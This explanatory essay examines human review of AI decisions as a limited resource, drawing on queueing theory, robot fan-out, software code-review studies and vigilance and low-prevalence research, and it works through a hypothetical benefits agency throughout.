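# Human review of AI decisions as a scarce resource: capacity, attention and the economics of what to check

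## What it takes to review an automated decision

Public agencies, hospitals, insurers and software firms now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make decisions that people used to make one at a time, such as whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit, whether a scan shows bleeding, or whether a change to a program is safe to install. Many also appoint people to check the results. In human review, a person examines a single automated output and has the power to change or stop it. Human review is narrower than "human oversight", which the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight to also include work on the system as a whole, such as monitoring its performance over months, retraining it and enforcing the rules that govern its use.

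Review is scarce because a machine can make another decision at almost no cost, while a person still needs minutes to check it. The gap is widest with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who receive intermediate actions and outputs faster than they can meaningfully read them. Someone then has to choose which outputs a limited number of people will read, and how closely.

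### A benefits agency and one refused claim

A hypothetical benefits agency uses a system that decides 10,000 claims a day and gets 2% of them, or 200, wrong. The agency employs five reviewers, who each have six hours of reading time a day, or 1,800 minutes in total. The system drafts its decisions during the day, and a reviewer may open any claim and change the outcome until the agency sends out the letters in the evening.

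One of the 200 is about a woman who has applied for housing support. Her latest payslip includes back pay from the winter. The system mistakes the total for her normal monthly wage, places her above the income limit and refuses the claim in a well-written letter that cites the correct rule.

A reviewer who opens this claim first reads the decision letter and finds nothing odd, because she can see the error only by checking the letter against the payslip. She then gathers evidence by opening the payslip, finding the line for back pay and comparing it with earlier months. Next she judges the decision, which requires knowing that the rule counts only regular income. Finally, she overturns the refusal and records why. If reading, judging and correcting take a minute each and gathering evidence takes three, the review takes six minutes, half of them spent on documents the system had already processed.

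The steps draw on different resources. Reading takes time and attention, and gathering evidence takes more of both, along with access to the records. Judging the case takes expertise, and correcting the decision takes authority and some willingness to contradict the machine. Gaube and colleagues similarly divide the process into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and they attach preconditions that help to locate a failure. The relevant information must be available to the reviewer, who must notice it and interpret it correctly. She must also be able to act, and an effective action must still be possible. The refusal of the woman's claim could therefore survive review because the payslip is missing from the file, because the reviewer skims past the back pay, misreads the rule or lacks system permission to reopen claims, or because the letter has already gone out.

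Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that checking generated prose takes an extra step. The reviewer must first work out whether a passage is a statement of fact, an inference or an opinion, because each calls for a different standard, whereas someone checking a thermometer reading already knows it is a temperature. Naito also distinguishes judging an output from responding to it, and argues that better accuracy does little to reduce the work of responding, because a more accurate system that produces more accepted outputs creates more follow-up work for people.

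Gathering evidence is the step a reviewer can most easily skip without noticing the loss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of errors in long automated tasks, cites a controlled experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that gave no outward sign, because they ran generic checks instead of producing evidence that would have exposed the fault. A reviewer at the agency who did the same would confirm that the letter cites a real rule and that the sums add up, and the woman's refusal passes both checks.

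### Before, during or after the decision

A reviewer can take part at three points in the process. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish the first two by whether a decision can take effect without the reviewer.

- **Approval before an action.** The decision cannot take effect until someone signs it. Baum and Laux call this person a gate; the common phrase is a human "in the loop".
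- **Monitoring with power to intervene.** The decision takes effect by default, but a person can stop or alter it first. This person is a switch, or a human "on the loop".
- **Inspection afterwards.** A person reads logs or past files at intervals. The corrections apply to how the system behaves from then on.

The agency's reviewers are switches, since a claim that nobody opens still goes out in the evening. If the agency required a signature on every letter, the same five people would become gates. At six minutes a claim, they would clear 300 by evening and leave 9,700 claimants waiting. Baum and Laux's test is whether the person can still act before the decision takes effect, however long that takes, so reviewing a claim in the few hours between draft and letter does not count as after-the-fact inspection.

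If a reviewer had found the woman's claim a week later, the agency could have reopened her case and changed how the system handles back pay, sparing the next claimant. But she would have spent that week without support. The European Data Protection Supervisor concentrates on real-time oversight for this reason in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), describing it as potentially the most consequential stage because the operator can still prevent the harm.

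Approving each decision individually is probably the safest choice when there are few of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and warns that it degrades into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Supervision through aggregate figures copes with volume but reveals harm to individuals late. The book recommends combining the forms according to stakes, keeping case-by-case approval for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which builds on Baum and Laux, goes further and holds that an approval step people complete as a matter of routine provides no oversight. Signatures on all 10,000 letters would therefore be weak evidence of how many anyone had examined.

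Frequent human involvement is nonetheless common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems in 26 fields, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

### Errors made, errors caught

Four rates describe how well review works. The error rate is the share of automated outputs that are wrong before anyone reviews them, which is 2% at the agency. The catch rate is the probability that a reviewer detects an error in an output that contains one. The false alarm rate is how often a reviewer rejects a correct output or changes it for the worse. Coverage is the share of all outputs that a person reviews.

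The system's errors reach the public unless a reviewer opens the claim and also detects the fault:

errors reaching the public = errors made − errors reviewed and caught

If reviewers pick claims at random, the second term is easy to compute. Let *V* be the number of decisions, *p* the error rate, *c* the coverage and *d* the catch rate. Reviewers see a share *c* of the *Vp* errors and catch a share *d* of those they see, so *Vp*(1 − *cd*) errors get through. Naito's version is *Vp*(1 − *d*), where *d* combines coverage and catch rate. Separating the two is useful because low coverage and a low catch rate have different remedies.

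At six minutes a claim, 1,800 minutes is enough to review 300 claims, or 3% of the total. Those 300 claims contain six errors on average. The catch rates below are illustrative assumptions.

| Arrangement | Claims reviewed | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors reaching the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | – | 0 | 200 |
| Six minutes a claim | 300 | 70% | 4.2 | 195.8 |
| Six minutes a claim, perfect reviewers | 300 | 100% | 6 | 194 |
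| Every claim, 10.8 seconds each | 10,000 | 2% | 4 | 196 |

The second and fourth rows show nearly the same result for different reasons. The careful reviewers in the second row fail because they see only 3% of the claims. In the fourth row, reviewers open every claim but spend only 10.8 seconds on each and catch too few of the errors, yet an official report on the agency could truthfully state that a person had looked at every decision. The third row shows that training alone would not solve the problem, since flawless reviewers who saw the same 3% would stop fewer than two more errors a day than the careful ones.

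Reviewers can find more errors if the 300 claims they check are selected by a method that does better than chance. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, argues that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on the reviewers' competence, although its experiment did not test the reviewers themselves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The difference in accuracy is too small to account for that gap, and a plausible explanation is that one system gave better signs of where its mistakes were.

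The identity covers only the system's own errors, but the public also bears the reviewers' false alarms. Of the 300 claims reviewers open, about 294 are correct. If reviewers wrongly change 2% of these, they create roughly six new errors while removing 4.2 of the system's, and the agency would have done slightly better with no review. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person accumulates uncertain evidence until it seems strong enough to justify stepping in. A reviewer who demands less evidence catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. When errors are rare, correct claims so outnumber wrong ones that even a small false-alarm rate matters.

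The agency's records don't show most of these quantities. They show how many claims staff opened and how many they changed, but not the errors staff missed, unless a claimant complains. Naito observes that an institution's feedback responds only to the errors the institution detects. If corrections at the agency fell from four a day to two, the system might have improved, or the reviewers might have stopped looking for errors.

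### The price of a minute

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon described the underlying problem in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971). He argued that information consumes the attention of those who receive it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He compared this to a growing number of rabbits making lettuce scarce, in a passage that Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints. Simon thought that someone must decide how to divide scarce attention among the things that could use it up.

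He makes two further points that bear on review. The first is that the recipient bears most of the cost of information, so the cost of a newspaper should include the time spent reading it as well as its price. A benefits system may draft a claim decision for a fraction of a cent, but the agency must also pay for six minutes of a trained person's time. The second is that a machine that processes information for people reduces the load on the rest of an organisation only if it takes in more information than it puts out. A system that condenses a forty-page file to a two-line decision meets that condition as long as the reader can rely on the two lines. If she must check them against the file, she has to read the forty pages as well as the decision.

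Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, quotes Simon's example of an organisation that forgot this. A foreign ministry's teletypes fell behind whenever there was a lot of world news, so it replaced them with much faster line printers. Apparently no one asked whether the minister and the other officials who read the dispatches could deal with the larger volume.

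A reviewer who spends thirty minutes on one difficult claim gives up five ordinary reviews, which are the opportunity cost of that half hour. The loss doesn't appear in any budget, because the agency pays the same wages either way, but it falls on claimants whose files nobody opened. The difficult claim may well deserve the time. But almost any review has some chance of finding an error, so the agency should ask whether the same minutes would have found more elsewhere, not only whether the review was worthwhile.

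### Time, attention, expertise and motive

Reviewers' time most directly limits coverage, but it also limits the catch rate, because an agency short of hours can shorten each review instead of doing fewer. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where promotions that cut examiners' hours per application led them to search less and grant more patents, with lower average validity.

A reviewer with enough time may still miss what is on the page, because attention declines with repetition. Mitchell and colleagues report "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, who get so many permission requests that they stop looking closely at what they approve. Reviewers also need expertise. A fully alert reviewer who does not know how the rule treats back pay will confirm the woman's refusal. The EDPS describes how judges and police officers in the Basque Country used a risk score for partner violence,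 often without enough training to interpret it, and sometimes followed it uncritically.

The fourth limit is motive. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax data against the income that welfare recipients had reported, and sent debt notices where the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, they had the knowledge and, in theory, the power to override the system, but performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many employees processed notices without proper review.

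*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) gives a similar list. According to the EDPS's summary, overseers need a means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role. The last of these corresponds to motive. Time is not on the list, but the EDPS adds that organisations must provide it. Authority, by contrast, is part of what review means, so a nominal reviewer without it is not reviewing in any useful sense.

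Organisations often face several of these limits at once. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups with different levels of support. Advisers had the right to change the result. The EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to use that right, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. More staff would have eased the workload without addressing the managers' objections.

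## Review capacity: hours, queues and volume

Review capacity is the number of outputs that the available reviewers can examine to a stated standard in a given time:

review capacity = reviewers × minutes each ÷ minutes per case

The benefits agency's five reviewers can check 300 claims a day at six minutes each, or all 10,000 at 10.8 seconds each. Giving every claim six minutes would take 167 reviewers, or 334 if the system's output doubled. More computing power could double the output within days, but hiring and training reviewers takes months. Until then, the agency can review more claims only by lengthening the working day or shortening each review, and a shorter review may no longer meet the standard.

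### Why queues form early

Cases start to wait well before reviewers run out of hours, because they arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. Consider a single reviewer at the agency who must sign each claim before it goes out. At six minutes a claim, she clears ten an hour on average. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple result for the average time between a claim's arrival and her decision:

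time in system = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

The formula holds if claims arrive at random, she reviews them in order, and review times follow an exponential distribution, which means they vary widely around their average.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of capacity in use | Average time in system | Average number of claims in system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 |
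| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours | 99 |

If a reviewer can handle ten cases an hour, an increase in arrivals from eight an hour to 9.5 adds less than a fifth to her workload but quadruples the average delay. She cannot save spare minutes at nine o'clock for a rush at eleven, and the higher volume cuts the time she has to catch up after a rush from about twelve minutes an hour to three. Above ten arrivals an hour, the average delay never stabilizes, and the backlog grows for as long as the overload lasts.

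Real waits can be shorter than these figures suggest. If a claim arrived exactly every seven and a half minutes and took exactly six to review, none would wait. The figures are also long-run averages, and at 99% of capacity a queue needs far more than one working day to reach its average length. If five reviewers share one queue, each claim goes to whoever is free first, and the average time falls to about nine minutes at 80% of capacity and 27 minutes at 95%. But that time still triples between 80% and 95%, so an organisation that staffs for exactly the expected volume should expect long waits.

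The agency's current reviewers have no queue, because any claim they haven't opened by the evening goes out unreviewed. Queues form where a decision has to wait for approval, as most software changes do.

### One operator, many machines

Roboticists have a formula for a closely related problem. Fan-out, as Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, define it, is the number of robots that one person can operate at the same time. It depends on how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops too far, which is its neglect time, and on how long a person needs to set it right, which is the interaction time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use neglect time as their measure of a robot's autonomy. Each robot occupies its operator for one interaction in every cycle of neglect and interaction, so:

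fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

A robot that runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help takes up a tenth of its operator's time, so one operator can look after ten robots.

The formula also applies to AI agents whose work a person checks. If a coding agent takes 30 minutes to write a change and a developer needs ten minutes to review it, she can keep four agents busy. If a newer agent writes the same change in five minutes, her fan-out falls from four to 1.5. She still reviews six changes an hour in both cases, because each review takes ten minutes. A faster agent raises her output only if its work also takes less time to check.

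Researchers disagree about how well the formula predicts real limits. In the simulations in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, the largest workable team was never smaller than the fan-out estimate, and its size depended on how much neglect and interaction times varied and on the order in which the operator served the robots. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation, finds the older models too optimistic because a measured neglect time mixes the robot's ability with the operator's behaviour. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) propose a revised model and report that it is more accurate. One plausible reason for the disagreement is that simulated operators turn to the next robot at once, while real operators may not notice that a robot is waiting.

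Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 driverless taxis, or about one for every 43 cars. The assistants answer questions that the driving software sends in uncertain situations, rather than watching the cars continuously, and the software can reject their advice. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week. Waymo reports over 400,000 rides a week, so the company has less than two minutes of assistants' time available per ride.

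That average doesn't show when many cars need help at once. If a power cut knocked out traffic lights across a city, hundreds of cars might request help together, creating the kind of queue that forms near full capacity. Outsiders can't calculate how close the companies come to this. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the office questioned in 2026 refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Prompt answers can also be wrong. The report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

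### A company that doubled its output

Volume has risen fastest in software, which also has the best records. A developer submits a change as a pull request, a set of proposed edits that a colleague normally reads before it is merged into the shared program. The hosting service logs who wrote the change, who reviewed it, what they said and how long it took.

These logs come from an unnamed mid-sized software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within twelve months, and the company did not limit spending on the tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

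The company reached its target in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers hadn't simply cut their work into smaller pieces.

It is less certain how much of the increase AI caused. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to coworkers whose use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use in April 2026. But developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools, and two stricter methods put the average effect nearer 15%, with weak or no statistical significance. Reviewers received the additional pull requests whatever the cause.

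The volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The company used software to cover most of the gap. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%.

He and colleagues also found that the share of pull requests with a written review comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved silently, without a comment, stayed at about half. The median reviewer commented on roughly three pull requests a month both before and after the increase, but silently approved about twice as many afterward. These figures don't prove that reviewers skimmed, because a silent approval can follow a careful reading that finds nothing wrong. Still, the steady three a month would be expected if each reviewer had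 a fixed amount of close attention and read the extra pull requests less carefully.

Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They drew about 9% more comments but went through no more rounds of revision, which He and colleagues interpret as reviewers engaging more closely rather than authors doing extra rework. The label is not random, and AI-written changes may be harder in ways that size does not capture.

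Across the company, delays peaked in 2025, when one merged pull request in ten took longer than about 66 hours from first edit to merging, and then fell. Among pull requests with a commented human review, the equivalent figure rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The company recovered its speed by sending fewer changes through this slower human review. Late in the period, it let some through on AI review and automatic approval.

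The usual indicators of quality barely changed. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change (reverts) declined slightly. As they argue, this is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it falls well short of showing that quality stayed the same.

Managers can learn little from a merge rate once the people and tools approving changes have become more lenient. A revert requires someone to notice a fault and trace it to a particular change, and people at this company were reading a smaller share of the changes. Reverts also miss code that works at first but is hard to maintain later. Developers can also repair a fault with a new pull request instead of reversing the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times with AI use, while pull requests overall grew 1.8 times. Without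 records from the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes addressed old defects or new ones. They found that developers were no more likely to follow their own AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature, but they could not match fixes to the files that earlier changes had touched.

### Review rates on GitHub

One company with unlimited tool budgets may not be typical. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied public AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters to June 2026. They are concerned with the companies building the most advanced AI, and they quote a prediction by one of them, Anthropic, that "human review will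 become the bottleneck to AI development" if people can't keep pace with the code.

The results are less dramatic than predicted. About 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use were reviewed by someone other than the author, much as in early 2024. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use, but that gap disappears when Bodkin and colleagues weight the data by contributor.

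The two methods give different results because one averages across changes and the other across contributors. Suppose nine contributors each submit ten AI-written changes, of which colleagues review eight, and a tenth submits 110, of which colleagues review half. The review rate across all 200 changes is 63.5%, but the average across the ten contributors is 77%, because the tenth counts no more than the others. So most of the missing reviews on GitHub seem to be for changes by a minority of heavy contributors, and the typical contributor's AI-written work gets about as much review as anyone else's. Both figures are useful, but an organisation worried about unread code needs the rate across changes, since a fault does the same damage whoever submitted it.

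The effect of volume is clearer among the accounts with the most changes. Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in some quarter, presumably with automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% by the recent period. In projects that were active throughout, the recent figure was about 40%. The accounts were selected by volume alone, so the drop can't be confidently attributed to AI.

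Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with detectable AI use and to 46% for the rest. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests reduced attention, but reviewers might equally have spread the same attention over more code. The median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024, so if reviewers had written as many comments as before, the rate per line would have dropped to about 35% of its earlier level. The two measures cover somewhat different groups, so the match is only rough, but the pattern resembles the three commented reviews a month at the company with the doubling target.

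Other GitHub data suggest the opposite. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that more than half of merged pull requests written by AI agents had no human review in mid-2025, but that by early 2026 the share had fallen towards the 14% typical of human-written ones. Much of this added review, however, comes from the person who set the agent its task. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that person counts as a reviewer, but less if they count as the author. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that such records cannot be used to tell whether oversight is growing or shrinking. The company data are firmer on this point, because He and colleagues counted only reviews by someone other than the author and followed one organisation throughout.

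### What overloaded reviewers do

When an organisation has more cases than its reviewers can handle, it can let cases wait, read them faster, exempt some from review, or limit how many arrive. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) found all four at a large multinational software company, where they interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. About 56% said that keeping up had become harder since colleagues began writing code with AI, while 22% said it had become easier. Only 9% of those invited responded, and people who struggle with review may have been more likely to answer.

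Suppose twelve claims an hour now reach the agency reviewer, who can clear ten. If she lets them wait, the backlog grows by two an hour, or twelve over a six-hour day, and carries over to the next day. Waiting preserves the standard of each review and makes the shortage visible, but it can't continue indefinitely. In software, waiting also causes problems because colleagues keep altering the code around the unreviewed change. One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed could produce five pull requests a day but found that handling feedback and getting them through the system held him back.

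If the reviewer tries to keep up by reading faster, five minutes a claim is still too slow. She would clear twelve an hour, which only matches arrivals, so the queue would keep growing. To bring the average time back to half an hour, she must clear fourteen an hour, spending less than four minutes and twenty seconds on each. Of the survey's respondents, 42% felt pressure to review faster more often than before, while 13% felt it less often. Similarly, 47% fell short of the thoroughness they wanted more often, while 19% did so less often. "They want an approval, they don't want a review," one interviewee said of authors. Some of the time saved comes from reading for different things, since 71% said their reviews now concentrate more on design and purpose. The rest comes from checking less carefully, which means catching fewer errors, and tired reviewers miss even more.

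AI reviewing tools are supposed to let people read faster without that loss. Most respondents who used them thought the tools improved both speed and quality. Yet Newman and colleagues found that users reported slightly more trouble keeping up with reviews than non-users did. They suspect that heavy workloads lead people to adopt the tools, rather than the reverse. The tools can also fail Simon's test of putting out less information than they take in. 53% of respondents found AI comments too long or complicated at least half the time.

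Exempting cases from review relieves the queue at once, but here too, removing only the excess is not enough. Exempting two of the twelve hourly claims still leaves the reviewer at full capacity. She has to skip four, a third of the total, to return to eight arrivals and a half-hour wait. The company with the doubling target ended up close to that proportion, with 32% of pull requests receiving no human review. Cases can also go unreviewed without anyone deciding to exempt them: 15% of respondents to the survey said that at least half the time colleagues merged a pull request they had wanted to review. He and colleagues recommend that organisations choose in advance which changes may skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

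Restricting what authors can submit also reduces the number of cases arriving for review, but without letting cases through unread, because authors hold them back, shrink them or drop them. About 41% of Newman and colleagues' respondents had used or seen a rule that authors must review their own changes before submitting them. The same share had met a rule that a change must be finished and passing its tests, and 18% had seen size limits that block very large changes. Asked to pick the two most helpful measures from a list of fourteen, respondents chose self-review most often (27%). These are opinions, and the study did not measure whether any of the rules caught more errors or shortened the queue. The rules shift some of the checking work to authors, who can produce less as a result. Authors have little reason to accept that voluntarily in a company that rewards people for the number of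 changes they merge.

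## Attention: why reviewers miss errors in front of them

A reviewer at the benefits agency can have the woman's payslip open, with the line for back pay in view, and still confirm the refusal. Psychologists have described three effects that could cause this, which writers on AI often treat as one.

People detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch for them. This vigilance decrement would make the reviewer more likely to miss the back pay late in a long stretch of reading than at the start. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This low-prevalence effect could lower her catch rate all day, because only one claim in fifty is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it, could mislead her on the first claim of the morning, because she has read the system's answer before she looks at the payslip.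 A break may restore a tired reviewer's attention, but it doesn't make errors more common or the letter less persuasive.

### Weaker judgment or a stricter threshold

Signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues apply to monitoring, can separate a weaker ability to spot errors from a stricter threshold for reporting them. A reviewer judges how suspicious each claim looks and raises an alarm when her suspicion passes a threshold, or criterion. Wrong claims look more suspicious on average, but some correct claims look more suspicious than some wrong ones. Her sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance in standard deviations between her average suspicion of wrong claims and her average suspicion of correct ones.

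In this illustration, correct claims have an average suspicion of 0, and suspicion follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups.

| Reviewer | Sensitivity (*d*′) | Threshold | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Worse at telling right from wrong | 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% |
| Stricter threshold | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Alert, but does not look at 40% of claims | 2 | 1 | 50% | 10% |

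A manager who tracks only the catch rate sees the same fall, from 84% to 50%, in each of the last three rows. Only the false alarm rates differ, and each case needs a different remedy. Training or a clearer display may help a reviewer who can't tell correct decisions from wrong ones. A reviewer with a strict threshold already has some suspicion and needs a reason to act on it. Neither remedy helps much when the reviewer has stopped looking.

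A strict threshold can also be the right one. To keep the expected cost of her mistakes as low as possible, a reviewer should raise an alarm only if her impression is more likely to come from a wrong claim than from a correct one by at least this factor:

(correct claims ÷ wrong claims) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed error)

If half of all claims are wrong and both mistakes cost the same, the factor is 1, and the alert reviewer's threshold is ideal. At the agency's error rate of 2%, the factor is 49. Her best threshold rises to about 2.9, and she catches only 17% of errors, even though her ability is unchanged. If, at the same error rate, a missed error costs ten times as much as a false alarm, her best threshold is about 1.8 and she catches 58%. Whether a catch rate is too low therefore depends on what each mistake costs.

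### Time on watch

Research on vigilance began with a wartime problem. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, British radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more of the blips that marked German submarines as their watch went on, even though they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated the problem in the laboratory.

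Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes Mackworth's test, in which a pointer moved around a plain white surface one step a second. Participants had to report each time it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or in 1% of its movements. Detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In many later experiments the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

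Mackworth also tried several remedies. A half-hour break after the first 30 minutes restored performance completely. Some participants watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for it made them worse overall, but they improved sharply when it arrived. Telling others to expect more signals when a simulated aircraft entered a danger zone made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, describes the phone call as a helpful interruption and says that urging people to be attentive had no effect. But the call both interrupted participants and encouraged them, so Mackworth's result can't show which of the two helped.

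Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about why observers detect fewer signals over time. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the decline that year to a stricter threshold for reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and M. Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. In 1977 John Swets reported that a stricter threshold nearly always explained at least part of the decline and often explained all of it. Two years later Raja Parasuraman found losses of sensitivity only when events came quickly and observers had to compare each one with a remembered standard. See and colleagues (1995) pooled 138 experimental conditions and found losses of sensitivity across a much wider range of tasks.

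Thomson and colleagues (2016) argued that many of these losses of sensitivity are artefacts of easy tests. If people raise almost no false alarms at the start, a stricter threshold lowers their catch rate but their false alarm rate can barely fall, so the usual formulas show a loss of sensitivity even if none occurred. They asked people to pick out the names of four-legged animals and added decoys, such as creatures without four legs, to produce more false alarms. When they compared only the targets with the decoys, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared but the stricter threshold remained. McCarley and Yamani (2021) avoided the problem by varying the strength of the signals, and found lower sensitivity, a stricter threshold and more lapses of attention.

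The reviewer's task of comparing one claim after another with a rule she remembers somewhat resembles Parasuraman's worst case. But these experiments mostly used flashes, tones and single symbols, up to dozens a minute, while she spends six minutes on each claim. They are stronger evidence for giving reviewers breaks than for any particular length of shift.

### When errors are rare

Mackworth's signals vanished within a second or so, but a suitcase X-ray stays on the screen until the examiner moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. A benefits claim also stays in view. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) studied this kind of search by asking participants to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs on a noisy background. Participants missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images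 contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Other researchers have replicated the effect many times. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one was much stricter, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, with no reliable change in sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller. Small studies reported the largest effects, a common sign of publication bias, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Professionals showed about the same effect as novices.

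*Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes how Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 images in one session, where half showed cancer. Readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. The rarity of cancer in the clinic may not explain the whole gap, because the radiologists in the session also knew they were in a study and that no patient was waiting for the result.

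One kind of error can be much rarer than errors overall, which may make reviewers more likely to miss it. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used millions of searches from a game in which players inspect luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. At the agency, 2% of claims are wrong, but perhaps only one in a thousand is wrong because of back pay. A reviewer could catch most of the common mistakes and still miss most cases like the woman's.

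Remedies have mostly disappointed. Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the task, including slower responses and searching in pairs, but only one raised detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That change inserted short bursts of common targets, with feedback on each answer, into long stretches of rare targets without feedback. False alarms also rose, as expected if searchers had lowered their threshold for reporting a target without seeing any better. Adding known targets to the search has had mixed results. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that it helped, while *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found it no better than a second reader.

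Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, traced many missed targets in laboratory searches to haste. People get used to answering that nothing is there, and sometimes they respond before they can act on what they have seen. Participants who could correct their last answer caught many of these slips. An undo button would help reviewers who realize at once that they approved too quickly, but not those who never saw the error.

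Reviewers may also stop paying attention altogether. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 people's searches for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attributes most of the misses at 10% to mind wandering. This doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence for a stricter threshold. As the last row of the earlier table shows, a person who ignores some cases raises fewer correct and false alarms, which an analyst who sees only the totals may mistake for a stricter threshold.

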